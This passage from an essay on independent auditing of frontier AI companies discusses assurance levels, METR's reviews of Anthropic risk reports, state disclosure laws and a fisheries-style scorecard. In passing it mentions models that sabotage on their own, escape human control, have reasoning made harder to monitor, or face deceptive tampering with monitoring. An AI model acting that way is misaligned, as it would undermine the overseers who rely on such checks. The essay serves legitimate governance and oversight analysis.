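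Their advice on vague promises is more useful. They suggest that a company turn each commitment into specific controls that a reviewer can mark yes or no. Suppose a company promises to keep its safety case (the written argument that a model is safe) accurate after release. The controls could include naming two people to monitor it, reviewing possible threats every quarter and meeting after each release. The reviewer then tests a random sample of the controls.

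This has a weakness too, since the company or a firm it hires would write the controls and could choose easy ones. Homewood and colleagues also propose that reviewers list any commitment too vague to check. The list would expose phrases like xAI's "may notify" without anyone having to decide whether the company had broken its commitment.

### Four levels of assurance

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) has proposed a more demanding scheme. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, launched the nonprofit in January 2026 on the principle that AI companies shouldn't audit themselves (Fortune, 2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors examine whole companies, including their computing hardware and decision-making, as well as individual models. It defines four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how confident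 an auditor can be in the conclusions.

| Level | Length | What auditors see | What they can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, plus a few internal documents about it | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 | Months | Some of the models' inner workings, samples of logs, incident records, staff across several departments | Problems in areas they didn't sample; hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
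| 3 | Several years | All models, relevant staff and safety decisions | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections by several teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Unlike the six access levels, the assurance levels depend on how much of each kind of evidence auditors see, for how long, and whether they can check it independently. An auditor at assurance level 1 already has access to models, but only briefly and for one system, and largely accepts the company's statements without checking them.

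Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. At level 2, auditors can repeat some of a company's tests and may catch it publishing only the favourable results. A fair score for implementation probably requires at least level 2. In January 2026, they thought auditors could reach level 2 by the middle of that year with enough investment, and levels 3 and 4 possibly in 2027.

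They call their cost estimates very uncertain. But a company that spends billions on computing could afford even several million dollars a year, so the shortage of qualified auditors is probably a bigger obstacle.

They also want each audit finding to name the model version and safeguards it covers, and to expire if the company changes them in a way that matters. A fisheries score based on data from 2003 to 2005 could still be informative in 2008, but an audit of an AI model may be out of date within weeks.

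### METR's reviews at Anthropic

METR has already done reviews with some inside access. In October 2025 METR (2025) reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful action that a model takes on its own. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and a draft of a critical review by one of its own teams. It also answered written questions and let METR interview key employees.

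Before anything was published, METR followed up on the answers to the questions and, in doing so, helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunication about whether its training methods could make a model's written reasoning harder to monitor. An outsider who could read only the finished report would not have found the miscommunication.

METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. It wrote two reviews because Anthropic sent it a revised, still unpublished text on 3 March (METR expected the company to publish a similar version). This time METR (2026) also judged Anthropic's redactions against four criteria. This is useful because only someone who has read a redacted passage can tell whether it hides a trade secret or an embarrassment.

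A third review concerned the risk that AI would automate AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on answers to more than two dozen questions and on five passages Anthropic had removed from the public version. Anthropic's argument also relied on evidence it had not published, and METR did not judge whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate.

In these reviews, METR assessed whether Anthropic's arguments about particular risks were sound. It did not assess whether the company kept its promises or test the security of the model weights, and it had to rely on what Anthropic chose to share and what employees told it. The reviews are probably closest to Brundage and colleagues' level 1, with better documents and interviews than that level requires. They still show that a company can open confidential material to critics and let them publish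 their conclusions.

### What the law makes available, and to whom

California law now requires large developers to disclose some of this evidence. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires them to publish a safety framework. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the framework must cover the security of unreleased weights and the internal use of models, among other subjects. These developers can therefore no longer stay silent on weight security, as most of the White House signatories did.

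A company may not have to write much, though. California State Assembly analysts noted that SB 53 set no particular standards for the disclosures. Companies may also redact their frameworks to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. But they must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk (Mayer Brown, 2025), which makes public documents somewhat better evidence than they were when Wang and colleagues did their scoring.

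California officials can learn about some of the level 6 subjects from reports that outside scorers can't see. Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), and state whether it involved a model in internal use. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. According to its official digest, *SB 53* exempts the incident reports from the state's public records law and lets companies submit the summaries confidentially.

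The law also protects whistleblowers, but Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group it covers. The special protections now apply to employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a skipped test may not qualify.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It will require developers to report critical incidents to the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement, but Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* lists its contents as contact details and ownership, which would hardly help a safety reviewer. The original bill required companies to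 hire outside auditors. Legislators dropped that requirement, but the department may consider requiring further reports or publications, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes.

Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI disclose information privately to the regulator or to businesses that build on their models, as Brundage and colleagues point out. Most of this information goes to European officials, who may therefore have a better basis for scoring companies than anyone outside government, but they have no duty to publish a ranking.

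*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, describes California's approach as letting companies design their own safety practices while officials check their claims. It concludes that the state still needs more capacity to evaluate models. California has begun to build this capacity with two recently signed bills. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. In November 2026 the state also recommended mandatory independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use, which legislators would still have to write into law.

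### Trade secrets, leaks and lawsuits

Companies have good reasons to be careful about which auditors they let in. An auditor who learns how one company trains its models could pass that knowledge to a rival, even unintentionally. There are so few qualified auditors that rivals may well share one.

Competitors considering a merger often let a separate "clean team" study the confidential figures and keep its members out of decisions where the knowledge would create a conflict. An AI company could similarly let reviewers read documents only on its premises or on devices it monitors, and divide the work so that no reviewer sees everything. Brundage and colleagues add that the company shouldn't be able to watch the reviewers' tests, because it could then train its models to pass them.

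Security is a stronger objection, since everyone who holds sensitive information is another target for thieves. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found third parties caused 247 security incidents at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They recommend vetting reviewers, limiting each one to the files needed for a task and recording every file they open. Reviewers rarely need a copy of the weights. They can usually judge how well a company protects the weights by examining who has access and trying to break in.

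For tests that require deeper access, software can let a reviewer run an agreed analysis without either side seeing the other's secrets. The nonprofit OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use, so it isn't yet a solution for frontier models. Banks and cloud providers routinely let private firms check their security, and these reviews may find weaknesses before thieves do.

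The legal objection is harder to answer. If a review shows that a company knew about a danger and did nothing, a victim's lawyer could use it as evidence of negligence. A company could hire a law firm for the review and keep the findings confidential under attorney-client privilege, but the public would then learn little. Brundage and colleagues instead propose limited legal protection for good-faith auditing that meets professional standards, without excusing harm the company causes. They also point out that an audit could help a careful company defend itself in court, though this will be more reassuring to companies that expect good results.

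Many employees have signed confidentiality agreements and may not know what they can tell a reviewer. Homewood and colleagues suggest that managers explain the limits of those agreements and tell staff what to share. A written waiver for the review would be safer, because an employee could show it to a lawyer later.

If a company refuses access without an adequate reason, Brundage and colleagues would have auditors count the refusal against it. The UBC team similarly counted a lack of information on illegal fishing against countries.

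## How the UBC method would have to change for AI companies

Most of the UBC score sheet would carry over to the AI companies' pledges, but the statistics, the timetable and the handling of missing evidence would have to change. Caddy thought that questionnaires on the fisheries Code could be adapted to other agreements with minor changes, which is about half right for these pledges.

### What carries over

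The most useful feature to copy is the clause number beside each question, which lets a party trace a bad mark to a text it agreed to. Questions for AI companies could cite the eight numbered clauses of the Seoul commitments in the same way.

The published 0–10 criteria would also work if reviewers choose their questions carefully. Pitcher advised dropping any question whose extreme answers are not clearly good or bad. "Does the company release its model weights?" would fail that test, because experts disagree about whether open weights make AI safer or more dangerous. Pitcher also wanted questions that scorers could answer for every party. Few questions about what happens inside AI companies meet that condition, so the rule for missing evidence matters much more than it did in fisheries.

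An audit of AI companies would also keep separate scores for intentions and implementation, and the lowest, best and highest score for each question. External validation needs to improve, and with only a few companies to cover, a second person could score each one from scratch before seeing the first scores. Nobody did this for the 53 countries.

Open correction is worth keeping because scorers make mistakes. Stelling and colleagues first calculated that a company copying its rivals' best passages would score 51 percent for its safety framework. Their revised paper raises that figure to 54 percent, and the risk analysis figure from 28 to 39 percent. Anyone could have found the error by checking the published scores. But companies mostly report errors that lower their scores, and all eight formula makers that commented on ATNI's draft policy scores ended up with higher ones. Scorers should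 also invite corrections from critics and former employees, and list every change they make. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors in an audit but not influence its conclusions.

### Nine companies are too few for the map

Rapfish, the software that placed the 53 countries on a map, needs more parties than the AI industry has. The UBC team's rule of thumb was three parties for every question in a field, and its fields had between six and nine questions. The Future of Life Institute grades nine companies, which would allow three questions per field, and the six signatories of the White House Accord would allow two.

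One way round this is to treat the same company in different years as separate cases, since Pitcher designed the method to follow a fishery over time as well as to compare fisheries. Nine companies scored in four annual editions would make 36 cases, enough for 12 questions. But it would take four years to produce the first map, and the 36 scores would contain less information than scores from 36 different companies, because a company's scores tend to be similar from year to year.

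A better reason to drop the map is that it makes each company's score depend on its rivals' scores. A question counts for less when the companies' scores on it are more spread out, and in a group of nine, a single company can change that spread a great deal.

Suppose a company scores 8 on one question and 2 on another, and the standard deviations for those questions are 1 and 2. The simplified weighting described earlier, which weights each question by 1 divided by the square of its standard deviation, gives the company (8 × 1 + 2 × ¼) ÷ 1¼, or 6.8. If a rival's score on the first question then falls from an average 7 to 1.5, the standard deviation for that question rises to about 2. Both questions now count equally, and the first company's score drops to 5.0, although it has changed nothing. In a group of 53, the same fall would have lowered the company's score only to about 6.3.

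A simple average on a scale with fixed limits avoids this. If 0 is the worst possible answer and 10 the best, a company's percentage is its average score times ten. The company in the example gets 50 percent both before and after its rival's score falls. Readers can check the calculation by hand, and a company's percentage changes from one year to the next only if its own scores change.

The scorers should average within each clause before averaging across clauses, so that a clause doesn't count for more just because it yields more questions. Nine companies make only 36 pairs, so the scorers could also run the UBC team's random draws and print how often each company beat each of the others, which would discourage readers from giving too much weight to a one-point lead.

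### Scores that go out of date

Pitcher and colleagues published their scores in 2008, using data mostly from 2003 to 2005. An AI scorecard with the same delay would mostly describe models that companies had already replaced.

Some aspects of a company change faster than others, though. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining slow-moving ones, such as governance and safety culture, once or twice a year, and reviewing releases, training runs and serious incidents as they happen. They would leave the fastest changes, such as those in a model's day-to-day behavior, to automated monitoring. A scorecard could follow the first two parts of this plan, with a full edition every year and updated scores on the relevant questions after each major release. Every implementation score would need a date and the name of the model it describes.

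The companies' promises change too. Google DeepMind and xAI both revised their safety frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them, so the team had to rescore the affected parts. Anthropic released version 3 of its framework after scoring closed, so the published scores still apply to version 2.2.

Reviewers therefore need two standards. They can score a company's intentions by comparing its current framework with the Seoul text, which no company can change alone, and its implementation by comparing its actions with the version of its framework in force at the time. A company that weakens its framework then loses points for intentions, even if the weaker promises are easier to keep.

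Google DeepMind's framework shows why the date matters. Under version 2.0, the company's written argument that a model was safe "will be updated" through adversarial testing and revisions to its analysis of threats. Under version 3.0, such arguments "may be updated if deemed necessary". If the company learned of a new threat after releasing a model and didn't update its argument, it would break the commitment in version 2.0 but not necessarily the one in version 3.0.

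A scorecard should also keep every old version of the frameworks and a public log of weakened passages, with the date of each change, both wordings, the company's reason and the effect on its score. The log should include omissions, which are easy to miss. An early OpenAI framework included a "dedicated workstream" for identifying new categories of risk, but by the time of the SaferAI study, no company scored more than 10 percent on that subject.

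An entry in the log doesn't prove bad faith, since, as Stelling and colleagues point out, a company may have learned that its original promise was badly designed. But a company that weakens a passage without explaining why should lose points on a separate question about transparency, because the Seoul text that AGORA reproduces requires companies to explain such changes.

### One Seoul clause as two questions

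Under Clause II of the Seoul text, companies should set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable and assess whether their models have breached them. The closest UBC question, on limit reference points for fish stocks, uses a single scale to score both estimating the limits and acting on them. The table keeps that scale's steps of 0, 3.5, 7 and 10 but scores plans and practice separately.

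| Score | Intentions: has the company published thresholds for intolerable risk? | Implementation: does it check its models against them? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No thresholds | No checks |
| 3.5 | Thresholds, but too vague for an outsider to apply | Checks on some models or some risks, or only after release |
| 7 | Thresholds that an outsider could apply to every severe risk the company tracks, with examples | Checks on every model for every threshold before release, with a record of how close each came |
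| 10 | The same, with an explanation of how the company chose them and what outsiders advised | The same, with new checks after major changes and outside testers who confirm a sample |

Both questions come mainly from clause II. The second also draws on clause I, which covers assessment before release and the use of outside evaluations. Scorers can give intermediate marks, as the UBC team did.

Real frameworks contain both vague and measurable thresholds. "Meaningful uplift", a common phrase for how much a model might help an attacker, would score about 3.5, because nobody outside the company can tell how much help is meaningful. One of OpenAI's thresholds for AI that improves itself is met when a generation's worth of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and this pace lasts for several months. An outsider with the right data could apply that threshold. Probably none of the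 twelve companies in the SaferAI study would have scored 10 for intentions, because none had documented how it decided what level of risk to accept.

Suppose a company tracks three severe risks. Its framework has testable thresholds for cyberattacks and for AI that escapes human control, but only a vague one for biological weapons. It gives examples but doesn't explain its choices. A scorer might give the company's intentions a 6, with a range from 5 to 7.

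The company released three models during the year. A reviewer with access to its test records finds that the company tested all three for cyberattack and loss-of-control risks before release. However, it finished the biological tests on one model two weeks late and kept no record of how close any model came to a threshold. The scorer gives it 4 for implementation, with a range from 3 to 5. Its total for the clause is 50 percent, the average of 6 for its framework and 4 for implementation. The separate scores show that the company's framework is better than its practice.

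### If the company withholds its test records

If the same company refused to show anyone its records and published nothing about its tests, its intentions score would still be 6, because the framework is public. Its total would depend on the rule for scoring missing evidence.

| Rule | Implementation score | Total if the company stays silent | Disclosure raises the total if the true score is above |
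|---|---|---|---|
| Worst score | 0 | 30% | 0 |
| No score | Left out | 60% | 6 |
| Wide range | 0 to 10, averaging 5 | 55% | 5 |

Since the true score is 4, disclosure would give the company 50 percent. That is 20 points more than it would get by keeping its records closed under the worst-score rule, but ten or five points less under the other two rules, so a sensible manager would keep the records closed under either of those.

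If the scorer leaves the question out, a company gains from disclosure only if its practice scores above the average of its other answers, so the companies with the best paperwork have the most reason to hide mediocre practice. The wide range better reflects what the scorer knows. If every score from 0 to 10 is equally likely, half the draws for the company's total fall between about 43 and 68 percent. But many readers will look only at the middle of the bar, and a company with poor practice benefits if they take it for an average one.

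Giving companies the worst score when they don't disclose their testing creates the right incentive, but it makes a company that tests carefully in private look like one that does no tests, as with the White House commitments.

A combination would work better. For undisclosed intentions, the worst score is fair, because clause II requires companies to set out their thresholds and the Seoul text requires them to publish a framework. An unpublished threshold doesn't meet that commitment. For implementation, the scorecard could print the whole range, here from 30 to 80 percent, and rank the company by the lower end. Missing information would then lower a company's rank as much as it does under the worst-score rule, but readers could see that the company might be doing much better.

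Companies will object that some evidence is too sensitive to publish. Clause VII partly supports this objection by letting them withhold information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. But it also calls for them to share more detail with "trusted actors", such as their home governments. A company that shows its records to a reviewer in confidence should get a normal score, and the lower end of the range should decide its ranking only if it refuses confidential review too. Companies and reviewers will disagree about which refusals are reasonable, so it would help to have the independent way of settling access disputes that Brundage and colleagues want.

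Published criteria also invite some gaming. The reviewer can limit it by not saying in advance which models' test records it will sample.

### How much work would it be?

The UBC team's five primary scorers produced 2,332 scores in just under three years. If all five had worked full time, which is unlikely, that would be about 15 person-years of work, or about 155 scores per person per year. This estimate includes the time spent finding evidence and writing the country reports, but not the time of the other reviewers and outside validators.

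An AI scorecard might have two questions for each of ten promises, one about intentions and one about implementation. Nine companies would then need 180 scores, or 360 if two people score everything separately. At the UBC rate, 360 scores would take one person about 2.3 years, so a team of five could finish in under six months.

Scoring intentions should take less time for AI companies than it did for fishing nations. The twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored ran to little more than 100 pages in total, while the UBC audit used roughly 2,500 references for its 53 countries. Explaining the scores would still take time, since the four researchers wrote over 100,000 words of reasons and suggestions for 780 scores, or about 130 words each.

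Scoring implementation would be the most expensive part. At the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate, the most basic kind of audit at nine companies would cost between $2.7 million and $5.4 million, and the next level at least $9 million. A scorecard team could hardly pay for nine audits a year itself, so it would have to base its scores on reports by auditors whom someone else had paid, and widen its score ranges where a report gave little detail.

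### A university, a non-profit or a public body?

A university team could start soonest. It has little reason to please the companies, and its researchers are used to publishing their methods. But academic projects depend on grants and on staff who leave, and the UBC audit ended after one round. Some AI researchers also have ties to the companies or hope to work for them. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial relationships and to wait before moving between auditing and industry. The same rules would suit scorers.

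A non-profit can make repeated scoring its main job, as ATNI has done with formula makers since 2013. It can also hire people with security experience and sign confidentiality agreements more easily than a group of students and professors. Its weakness is its funding, because people will suspect a campaign group of wanting low scores and a company-funded body of wanting high ones. Several funders with different interests would help. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for public assessments of the quality of audits. A scorecard could draw on the same mix, as long as it didn't depend on any single company's money.

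A public body could learn more about what happens inside the companies than either, if a law gave it the right to demand records. Its work also wouldn't end when a grant ran out. But FAO's managers hesitated to publish even examples of bad practice, and World Bank staff changed countries' data under pressure from their superiors. A government that depends on a few AI companies for defence or economic growth might be just as reluctant to give one of them a failing score.

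Brundage and colleagues propose a compromise for audits. Private auditors, some of them non-profits, would examine the companies. A separate non-profit would oversee the auditors, much as a board oversees those who audit American companies' accounts. The government would approve the non-profit's standards, and auditors could lose their accreditation. Many of the proposal's authors work for organisations that could gain business or influence from such a scheme, including METR, SaferAI and Brundage's own institute, so it is natural that they favour a large role for private auditors. But their argument that governments lack the staff and speed to do all the work is plausible.

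That oversight body would judge auditors, not rank AI companies, so somebody would still have to produce the scorecard. A non-profit with mixed funding looks like the best host, with university researchers independently scoring the companies a second time. The non-profit could publish the half of the scorecard that covers intentions within months, using only public documents. For the other half it would need the auditors' findings, which the companies that signed the White House Accord have not promised to release. The oversight body could solve this by accrediting only auditors who publish a summary of their findings in a standard form.
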